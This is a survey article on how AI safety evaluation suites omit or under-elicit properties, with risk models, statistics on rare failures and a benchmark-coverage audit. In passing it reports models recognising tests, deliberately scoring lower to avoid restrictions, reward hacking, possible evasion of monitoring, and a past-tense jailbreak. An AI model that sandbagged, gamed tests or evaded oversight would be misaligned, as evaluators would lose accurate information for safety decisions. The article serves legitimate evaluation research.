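# Properties that AI evaluation suites leave out or fail to elicit, and how this biases safety assessments

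## What an evaluation suite measures, and how a property gets left out

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests whose results people use together to judge an AI model. AI developers run suites before releasing a new model, and government institutes, universities and specialist firms run others. Each test measures a property of the model, meaning anything true of it that a test could reveal, such as its skill at writing software, its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, or its readiness to agree with a user who is wrong. No suite measures every property that bears on safety. Suites omit some properties entirely and measure others with tests too short or too artificial to show their full extent. The people judging the model therefore have incomplete information, and they usually can't tell directly how much is missing.

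### What a suite contains and what depends on it

Much of a typical suite consists of benchmarks, standard sets of tasks scored in a standard way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, gives as examples multiple-choice questions, software engineering problems and office work in simulated companies. Other tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Some tests need human participants. In an uplift study, one group does a task with the model's help and another does it without, and the difference between their results is the model's contribution. Developers usually publish the results of a suite in a system card, a report on testing and safety that accompanies the model.

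Developers run most of these tests themselves. However, the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code exempts models already proven comparably safe and developers that cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

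Developers base release decisions partly on evaluation results. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document that ties safeguards to levels of capability or risk. Under the OpenAI framework, as summarised by Bengio and colleagues, the company must halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level in a field such as cybersecurity, until specified safeguards are in place. Several developers released models with extra protections that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also matches protections to thresholds, though it calls for a reasoned case for safety rather than a pass on a fixed list of tests. If the tests miss a capability above a threshold, the safeguards tied to that threshold may never be applied.

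### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They attribute this gap to several weaknesses in current testing. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they claim to measure, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Good scores also carry over poorly to real use. One study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found that models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Testers also cannot foresee every way in which a model will fail. In another study, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training.

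An evaluation can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. In one experiment, an AI agent wrote code that worked but needed a good deal of human repair before a real project could use it, so the test overstated the agent's ability. When a dangerous capability stays hidden during testing, the evaluation understates what the model can do, and the size of the error depends on how much of the risk lies in what nobody tested.

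*The Evals Gap* (2024), published by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, is an early statement of the problem. It uses "evals gap" to mean a shortage of tests, in which the number and quality of evaluations needed for rigorous safety claims could outpace those that exist. Apollo Research reported a consensus among developers, academics and government bodies that existing tests only spot-check each area of risk, though it based this on conversations rather than a systematic survey. It expected the shortage to grow unless more money and people went into building tests, because a more capable model can do more things and each of them takes a more elaborate test to examine. The 2026 account defines the gap more broadly, so that it also covers a suite with plenty of tests whose results do not carry over to use.

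### Capabilities, propensities and the effort of bringing them out

A capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, and a propensity is how it tends to behave in given conditions. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, contrasts what a model does when testers push it to its limit with what it does by default.

Capabilities and propensities also need different mathematics. The usual model of a capability comes from educational testing. If θ is the model's ability and b the difficulty of a task, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). This is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half where ability equals difficulty, and more ability always raises the probability of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends such curves to propensities, where more is not always better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*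 (2026) describes the method. Each task has an interval, and if no other property matters for the task, a model should succeed when its propensity lies inside the interval and fail when it lies outside. Researchers have applied the method to risk aversion, among other propensities. An investment adviser can be too risk-averse or not risk-averse enough, and a test of financial knowledge would not reveal either problem.

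Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing budget or further training to bring out a property in testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the Code of Practice requires methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what likely misusers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that also counts overcoming the model's refusals as part of elicitation. This matters because a model that refuses to answer a question about a toxin may still be able to answer it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what better elicitation shows. For propensities, extra pressure is less clearly an improvement, since it may produce behaviour that the model would rarely show on its own.

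Coverage is the share of relevant properties and conditions that a suite tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it using two sets. K_relevant contains the behaviours and capabilities that matter in the contexts under assessment, and K_assessed contains those that evaluation has adequately characterised. Coverage is complete when K_assessed includes everything in K_relevant. Nobody can write out K_relevant in full, so any figure for coverage depends on which risks someone has listed. The paper also cautions that incomplete testing creates uncertainty but does not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

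Red-teaming is an attempt by people or programs to make a model fail. Its advantage over a benchmark is that the attackers can adapt to the model they are testing. But the outcome depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test, or its reasoning that it is in one. It matters because a model with this ability can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

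### Four points at which a property drops out

A property can be left out of a safety judgement at four points: nobody lists it, somebody lists it but nobody tests for it, the test is too weak to show it, or the testers observe it but the people making the judgement do not take it into account. In the first two cases the property is omitted, meaning that no test in the suite measures it. In the third case it is under-elicited.

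Testers can only write tests for what they have thought of. Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that a safety benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that the developers fixed in advance, so a harm outside the set goes undetected however good the attacker is. The paper reports that non-English prompts to one open-weight model (one that anyone can download) surfaced harms that English benchmarks had missed. Evaluations can also leave out kinds of users. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) contends that developers implicitly assume a cognitively typical adult user when they evaluate their systems, which leaves the particular vulnerabilities of the young and the old unexamined.

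A developer may list a property without testing for it. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for AI systems that could automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Its evaluations for this threshold currently cover only AI research, because the company considers that field easier to assess and closer to the models' present strengths. Readers can see this omission because the policy names the other fields, but combinations of capabilities are easier to overlook. Grey and Segerie point out that deception and awareness of being in a test may each look manageable in isolation, while a model with both could recognise an evaluation and hide what it can do. There are also many combinations to test, since twenty capabilities form 190 pairs and even more groups of three.

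Something as small as a prompt's format can cause under-elicitation. HELM, a suite from Stanford University, used consistent prompts for models from different developers. Anthropic had trained Claude to expect a dialogue format that HELM did not use, and complained in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that the results gave a misleading impression of the model. Evaluators generally don't know how much more a test could have brought out. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that they had no principled way to quantify how hard they had tried, and could not put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. It compared this to the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers searched for them at length before release, it said, but users still found them in almost every new model within hours or days.

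Even a clear test result may not inform a developer's decision. Some tests for threats to national security need red-teamers with security clearances, who may not be free to tell the developer everything they found. In other cases, the result is reported but nobody knows how to act on it. Apollo Research got noteworthy results when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview model but found it hard to turn them into concrete recommendations, partly because there were no clear capability thresholds. Outsiders also cannot easily check what a developer did with such a result. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

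A model can get a good score on a test that has measured nothing. In October 2023, Anthropic described such a case with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests language models for social stereotypes along nine dimensions. BBQ scores range from −1 (strong bias against the stereotype) to 1 (strong stereotypical bias), with 0 meaning no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored exactly 0, which the staff took as a sign of progress. When they shared the result internally, one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at the company, asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions at all. The models were not answering them, and BBQ gives a score of 0 when there are no answers to measure for bias.

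The suite therefore under-elicited the models' actual bias, although the score looked like the best possible result. The fault was easy to find once somebody looked, because the missing answers were visible in the outputs. The suite lacked a simple control, and it was luck that someone who knew the benchmark well saw the score.

### Why some properties are hard to bring out

A control of that kind costs little. Other properties resist testing for reasons that more care alone does not remove.

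A test can be too short to reveal a property. An agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps with little supervision, may go wrong only after days of work, which an hour-long test would miss. Tests can also miss failures that occur only under rare conditions. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. The agent appeared to behave as intended until the researchers moved the coin. It then ignored the coin and went to the old location.

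Some properties depend on who or what a model is interacting with. Researchers who trained language models to sound warm or empathetic found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. These models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, and Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only in deployment with real users. A suite that tests one model alone also cannot reveal collusion, because collusion requires at least two parties secretly cooperating towards a shared goal.

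A property can also get left out because testing it takes too much work. Eight people spent six months building BBQ, about two person-years of work in all, and one of Anthropic's best engineers needed another uninterrupted week to get it running and tested. Some tests are also dangerous to run. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, testers may have to prompt it to carry out part of the work, and they may face legal consequences if it outputs controlled information.

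Models can recognise that they are being tested, a problem that builders of ordinary measuring instruments do not face. OpenAI's o3 model, given a set of unrealistic tasks, wrote in its reasoning that they might be "a clue for a policy test". In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Making tests longer or adding more of them does not solve this, since a model may recognise those too.

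Finally, testers may not agree on what to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, found no broadly accepted standard for comparing safety across models. Organisations differ in the threats they consider, the number of attempts they allow an attacker and the judges they use to score the answers. If one team gives an attacker ten tries and another a thousand, their success rates are not comparable. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

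## Theory: how a missing property changes the safety estimate

How much a gap in an evaluation suite distorts a safety judgement depends on how often the untested failure happens, how bad it is, and whether it correlates with the failures the suite tests. A simple model of risk combines these three factors.

### Risk as a sum

Safety engineers commonly treat the risk of a failure as its frequency times its severity. Suppose an AI model has N properties that can cause harm, and property i leads to f_i failures per 100,000 conversations, each with severity s_i. The true risk is

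R = Σ f_i s_i, summed over all N properties.

A suite covers only some of these properties, a set T, and may bring out only part of each. If e_i is the share of property i's failures that the tests bring out, the suite's estimate is

R̂ = Σ e_i f_i s_i, summed over the properties in T.

Subtracting the estimate from the true risk leaves two errors:

R − R̂ = Σ f_i s_i (untested properties) + Σ (1 − e_i) f_i s_i (tested properties).

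The first sum is the error from omission, and the second is the error from under-elicitation. If every e_i is at most 1, neither sum can be negative, so both errors can only push the estimate below the true risk. The model also assumes that each failure counts once and that properties don't combine. Two properties that do harm only together would need an extra term for the pair.

Most benchmarks don't provide enough information to apply this model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied solely or mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

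A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each type of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that request is in real use. In their tests, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the request was gives about one self-harm failure per 90,000 queries of all kinds and one sexual-content failure per 110. These estimates don't account for severity, and a bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage.

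Yu and colleagues included severity in a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation assumes that many more teenagers use it. The ratio is rough because it depends on assumed market shares and usage.

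### A worked example

In this example, a model has five properties that cause equally severe failures. The evaluation suite fully elicits four of them and doesn't test the fifth. The developer then trains the model to do better on the suite. The figures, invented for illustration, are failures per 100,000 conversations.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tested property A | 2 | 1 |
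| Tested property B | 3 | 1.5 |
| Tested property C | 5 | 2.5 |
| Tested property D | 10 | 5 |
| **Suite's total** | **20** | **10** |
| Untested property E | 80 | 100 |
| **True total** | **100** | **110** |

Risk has risen by 10%, although the suite shows that it has halved. The suite now captures one failure in eleven, down from one in five.

Training removed 10 tested failures and added 20 untested ones, so the true risk rises only if an untested failure is more than half as severe as a tested one. If it is a tenth as severe, the true risk falls from 28 to 20, and the suite correctly shows a decrease.

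Under-elicitation affects comparisons differently. Suppose that property E doesn't exist and the tests bring out half of the failures from the other four. Between two versions of a model, the suite's total falls from 10 to 5 while the true total falls from 20 to 10. The suite understates both totals but measures the halving correctly, because it brings out the same share of failures in each version. If that share changes, the comparison is wrong. For example, if training only made the model better at recognising tests, so that the share fell from all to half, the suite's total would fall from 20 to 10 with no change in how the model behaves in use.

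### Why an untested property might get worse

There are theoretical reasons to expect training to neglect whatever an evaluation leaves out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a result from economics that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In its model, an AI system divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. Dimension i has a true importance w_i, and the evaluation rewards it with weight r_i. The system behaves as if a covered dimension had weight λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i and an uncovered one had only (1 − λ)w_i. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour rather than the designers' real aims.

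For example, suppose there are five equally important dimensions, four of them covered, with every w and r equal to 1 and λ equal to one half. The uncovered dimension then has half the weight of each covered one. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the uncovered dimension gets a quarter as much effort as each covered one. Compared with an even split, quality is 8% higher on the covered dimensions, so every score the evaluators see rises, but it is 46% lower on the uncovered one. Total quality falls by about 2%.

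This shows neglect relative to the ideal, which is a weaker result than decline over time. A system with more effort to spend could improve on all five dimensions and still neglect the fifth. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions for an actual decline. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, the system's objective mentions only some, and more of one attribute leaves fewer resources for the others. If optimisation settles at a final state, it drives the unmentioned attributes to their minimum. Total value eventually falls below any given level if an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough and gains in other attributes cannot keep making up for the loss. In the paper's example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but not content diversity or community well-being, and total value rises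 at first and then falls.

Both models assume that the attributes compete for resources, so they don't cover cases where one fault causes both tested and untested failures and repairing it reduces both. They also concern measures that training optimises. A developer that runs a suite only to choose among finished models puts less pressure on the untested properties, though choosing among many models is also a form of optimisation.

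Wang and Huang expect coverage to shrink as AI agents gain tools, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tests. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension of quality, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and forty give at least 820. A suite with two tests per tool, each measuring a different dimension, would cover at most 36% of the dimensions with ten tools and 10% with forty. However, many pairs may carry almost no risk, so the share of risk covered need not fall as much as the share of dimensions covered.

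### Omitted variables and missing data

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of schooling on wages without data on ability. If more able people stay in school longer, the estimated effect of schooling includes some of the effect of ability. In a simple regression, this omitted-variable bias equals the effect of the missing variable multiplied by the strength of its association with the included one, so the bias is zero if either is zero.

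An omission from the risk sum lowers the total whether or not the missing property has any association with the tested ones. The association matters when people use the suite to judge change. Let ΔT be the change in tested risk and ΔU the change in untested risk, and write ΔU = δΔT. The true change is then (1 + δ)ΔT. When a suite shows an improvement, there are four main cases:

- If δ is positive, untested risk has fallen too, and the suite understates the improvement.
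- If δ is zero, the suite has the change right and only the level wrong.
- If δ is between −1 and 0, the improvement is real but smaller than it looks.
- If δ is below −1, the true risk has risen.

In the worked example, ΔT is −10 and ΔU is +20, so δ is −2 and the true change is +10. Estimating δ requires at least some measurements of the property the suite leaves out.

Untested properties can also be treated as missing data. If they were missing at random, evaluators could estimate total failures by scaling up from the properties they had tested. In the example, the four tested properties average 5 failures each before training, which suggests a total of 25 for all five. The true total is 100, because the untested property has 80 failures. An income survey has the same problem when the highest earners decline to answer. This may happen with AI models too, because the reasons a property is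 serious can also make it hard to test, as with help in building weapons. But if evaluators start with the worst risks they can think of and leave the lesser ones untested, scaling up from their results would overstate the total.

When an evaluation under-elicits a property, the recorded value is a lower bound, like a reading from a scale that stops at 100 kilograms. The problem is worse when missing data looks like a good result, as it did in Anthropic's bias test.

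### Why a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a success

A model that completes a dangerous task can do at least that much, but a failure may be due to either the model or the testing method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and Apollo Research reaches the same conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in its first evaluation. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

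Failing to elicit a capability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the method works on most models that have it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability, and her method works on 30% of models that have it. Barring a scoring error, a success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%. If her method worked on 90% of such models, a failure would lower it to 9%.

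The calculation requires knowing how often the method works, which evaluators rarely publish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Even that figure is too high if the model under test recognises the test and holds back while the reference model does not. Kaur, who works at APIsec's research lab, also points out that a high success rate for an attack does not by itself make a failed attack informative. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, its result gives no evidence of which kind a model is. A hundred messages from a red-teamer, each building on the last, count as one trial.

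Kaur disputes that a clean result is always weaker evidence than a failure when the question is how often a model fails, not whether it can. Suppose evaluators have 520 prompts and want to know whether the failure rate is 0.2% or 0.1%. By Kaur's formulas, seeing no failures lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 1.7, while seeing exactly one raises them by a factor of only 1.2. When failures are rarer, a single failure is the stronger evidence. If the candidate rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by about 3%, and a single failure nearly doubles them.

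Kaur's main example, where the higher failure rate is 1%, is weaker than it sounds. At that rate, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. Kaur is still right that a clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size is useful evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

### The rule of three

If a failure occurs with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np ≈ 3. So if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, seeing no failures puts the bound at about 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000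 would still show no failures 59% of the time.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, chance of appearing at least once in a million test conversations. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 100 million conversations would produce about ten such failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can turn improbable events into eventual certainties. A million test conversations without a failure would only put the upper bound at three failures per million, which allows for 300 in the same 100 million conversations. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a related method that bounds the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen.

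The rule also needs trials that are independent and that resemble real use. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model tends to respond to these similarly. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones, which raises the bound from under 0.6% to about 2%. This is a rough approximation. Resemblance to real use matters even more, because finding no failures on one kind of prompt sets no upper limit on the failure rate for another. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

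How a bound on single attempts translates into a bound on a long campaign also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that split a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure in real use sends it back to the beginning, these results support, with 97.5% confidence, a bound of 1% on its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chances of success in real use never exceed its chances from the prepared states, which the test does not check.

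### The assumptions behind a safety claim

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions. For an existing model they list three:

- **Comprehensive threat modelling:** the evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- **Proxy task validity:** the test tasks are good measures of the dangerous tasks they stand for.
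- **Adequate elicitation:** the evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities.

In the risk sum, threat modelling keeps the omission error small if every listed threat is then tested, and adequate elicitation keeps each e_i close to 1. Without proxy validity, we cannot treat a test result as information about real frequencies.

Claims about future models need seven assumptions because developers must rely on precursors, the weaker abilities they expect to see before a dangerous one. Three assumptions apply the list above to future threats and precursors. The other four are that a model must acquire the precursor before the dangerous capability, that the gap between them is wide enough for testers to notice, that developers track everything that makes models more capable, and that developers' forecasts are accurate.

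Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the concern is human misuse. Evaluators would then only have to elicit capabilities better than attackers can, for instance by using a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the claim that elicitation is adequate for a system that might act harmfully on its own, since it could deliberately underperform or have abilities that no tester knows how to elicit. They would have regulators halt development if a developer's justifications are inadequate.

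These assumptions are easier to refute than to confirm. A proxy is valid in their sense only if a model that can do the dangerous task must also be able to do the test task. A model that cannot write attack code might still break into a computer with code it finds online, and one such case would show that the proxy is invalid. The first GPT-4 Turbo result would have failed the elicitation assumption, but only the later experiment showed this. For high-risk systems, the proposal requires the assumptions to hold with very high probability, which would rule out many safety claims that rest on testing alone. Barnett and Thiergart would probably accept this, since they argue that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring safety.

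Their list, which they call non-exhaustive, covers assumptions about capabilities but not sample size. A developer could satisfy all three assumptions and still miss something a model does once in 10 million conversations.

### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, raise a problem that arises even when a suite tests the right property. They argue that a score is an inference about a model's capability, not a direct measurement of it, and that the inference depends on a theory of what capability means. Reporting average accuracy implies the simplest theory, in which a score equals true ability plus random error. That may be reasonable for people, whose slips tend to cancel out. A language model's errors can depend systematically on the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding instructions. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each:

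score = ability + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

If a benchmark uses a single phrasing for each question, nobody can separate ability from the effect of phrasing. This is close to omitted-variable bias, with the test conditions as the missing variable.

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters. They gave seven small open-weight models eight tasks with reworded versions of the questions and analysed the answers under four theories. Average accuracy and the educational-testing theory of ability and difficulty generally ranked the models in the same order. The other two theories break performance down into separate skills, such as social reasoning. One had no term for knowledge of the world, so it attributed poor results at recommending films to weak social reasoning. The other included world knowledge and gave markedly higher estimates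 of social reasoning from the same answers.

The experiment shows that an omitted skill can distort the estimate of a tested one. It cannot show which estimate was right, because the researchers chose the skills themselves and had no independent measure of them. The rankings agreed, which suggests that a simple average may be good enough for comparing models. The theory matters more when a safety decision depends on one particular skill or on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even a correct theory of capability would not cover how often people use the capability or how much harm results.

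### When an omission does little harm

An omission matters little if the missing property is rare and mild enough to add almost nothing to the total risk. It also doesn't change the decision if the tested risks alone exceed the threshold for extra safeguards, because adding another risk cannot lower the total.

An omission also does less harm when the missing property changes along with a tested one. If the untested failures in the worked example had halved from 80 to 40, the true total would have fallen from 100 to 50. The suite would still show only a fifth of the risk, but the 50% improvement it reported would be correct.

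Training on the tested property can break its link to the missing one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a correlation between a measure and its target in one setting does not establish that maximising the measure will maximise the target. Wang and Huang reach a milder conclusion in their model, where correlation reduces the neglect of dimensions the evaluation does not cover, but eliminates it only if the correlation is perfect. A developer who relies on such a link therefore has reason to check it again after training.

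### When the suite overstates danger

The estimate can exceed the true risk if some e_i is greater than 1, meaning that the tests produce more failures than real use would. This easily happens when a benchmark consists of hostile prompts. Benchmark failure rates are therefore not, in general, lower bounds on how often a model fails in deployment, although Yu and colleagues suggest treating them as lower bounds on risk and adding a safety margin. In their own figures, Claude 3 Haiku failed on about 15% of the test requests for sexual content, but people make such requests so rarely that the weighted rate is under 1% of all queries.

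A proxy task can also be easier than the dangerous task it stands for. Being able to answer written questions about a pathogen may be necessary but far from sufficient for making it, so a high score can overstate what a novice could do with the model's help, as a randomised trial in laboratory biology suggested.

Suites can leave out protections as well as hazards. If a model produces 100 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations and a separate filter blocks 90 of them, testing the model without the filter overstates the risk to users tenfold. The same test gives the right figure if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. Double counting also inflates the total, for instance when a suite records one harmful answer under both deception and bad medical advice.

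Errors in this direction also cause problems, including false alarms and misdirected auditing effort, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. A suite can make both kinds of error at once if its hostile prompts exaggerate common failures and it doesn't test for a rare, severe one. The two errors may partly cancel in the total estimate, but the developer would still put its safeguards in the wrong place.

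## Audits that compare test suites with lists of risks

Researchers can find some omissions without running a model, by checking an evaluation suite against a list of risks to see which of them no test covers. Such an audit reveals much less about whether the existing tests are strong enough.

### How an audit works

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a list of risks, capabilities or propensities, often from a regulation or a research taxonomy.
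2. Choose a corpus, meaning the set of tests to examine.
3. Label every test item with the entries on the list that it measures. An item can have several labels or none.
4. Count the items under each entry and look for entries with few or none.

The result is a table with a row for each entry and a column for each benchmark. The cell in row i and column j contains n_ij, the number of questions in benchmark j that have label i. If n_ij is zero for every benchmark, the corpus omits entry i.

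Two common methods summarise the other rows. Adding up the counts gives the largest benchmarks the most weight. Averaging the shares n_ij / N_j, where N_j is the total number of questions in benchmark j, gives every benchmark equal weight. A small benchmark devoted to one risk barely affects the sum but can dominate the average.

### Six benchmarks against the EU's list

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 194,955 questions. Its list comes from the EU Code of Practice, which names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities to consider when assessing systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most advanced general-purpose models might cause. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and the ability to evade human oversight. The propensities include discriminatory bias, lawlessness,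 and hallucination (presenting false information as fact).

To choose a corpus, the researchers read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that these companies used. They kept five whose questions might bear on the EU list:

- MMLU, a collection of questions in 57 academic and professional subjects
- BBQ, the test for social stereotypes
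- CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning
- Big Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that strong models had struggled with
- TruthfulQA, which tries to draw out common misconceptions

MMLU supplied 59% of the audit's questions and BBQ another 30%. The audit also included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, to test whether a newer benchmark would fit the list of risks better.

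A language model did the labelling. To check its accuracy, experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation first labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Three models then labelled the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. For capabilities, it reproduced 76% of the experts' labels, and 78% of the labels it assigned matched theirs.

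Hallucination had more than 100,000 questions, discriminatory bias about 56,000 and unreliable performance about 36,000. Five entries had none: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, AI research and development, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. The corpus contained only 31 questions on offensive cyber skills, 17 on CBRN threats, 15 on power-seeking, 11 on self-reasoning (a model's ability to reflect on its own processes and limits) and 5 on autonomy.

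The code also names four systemic risks but does not specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to each. Prandi and colleagues matched them to the risks themselves and added up the questions. The last column of this table gives the count for the single label closest to each risk.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of corpus | Questions with the closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
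| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading because it counts every question on hallucination or bias as a test of manipulation, and counts questions with two of the relevant labels twice. Questions directly about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people make up 0.3% of the corpus, so the corpus covers all four systemic risks thinly.

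### What the counts can and cannot show

A risk can have many test questions and still be poorly tested. Nearly 89,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, because the labelling treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model invents facts or just doesn't know the answer. Prandi and colleagues consider TruthfulQA's 738 questions a much better test. They also found that most of the 9,502 questions on processing images, sound and other media contain only text, and that most of the questions on misalignment with human values are exam questions about ethical theory.

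BBQ supplies 96% of the questions on bias. Some of Anthropic's models got a perfect score on it without answering the questions, so an audit can count more than 54,000 questions as coverage of a risk even if they measure nothing. Question counts can also understate coverage. Twenty carefully built simulations of an AI agent trying to disable its monitoring would make up 0.01% of a corpus this size, but they would reveal more about whether models evade oversight than any number of exam questions.

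Some of the labels also look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, but it is hard to see how academic questions could show what a model tends to do with its abilities. It also gave 1,852 questions the hallucination label and 1,855 the unreliable-performance label, which suggests that it attached all three labels to the same questions. The harmful-use label covers only 1% of the corpus, but its average share across the six benchmarks is 12%, almost entirely because of this exam. Prandi and colleagues interpret the average as a sign that harmful use is a high priority in the exam.

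The check against experts gives little support to the zero counts. If only 17 questions in the corpus concern CBRN threats, a sample of 597 would be expected to contain about 0.05 of them, so the kappa scores mostly reflect agreement on common labels. If the experts found no question about evading oversight in their sample, the rule of three would still allow for up to roughly 0.5% of the corpus, or nearly 1,000 questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zero counts would hold even with a significant margin of labelling error. They are probably right, but mainly because they examined exam questions, which give a model no monitor to evade and no other AI system to collude with.

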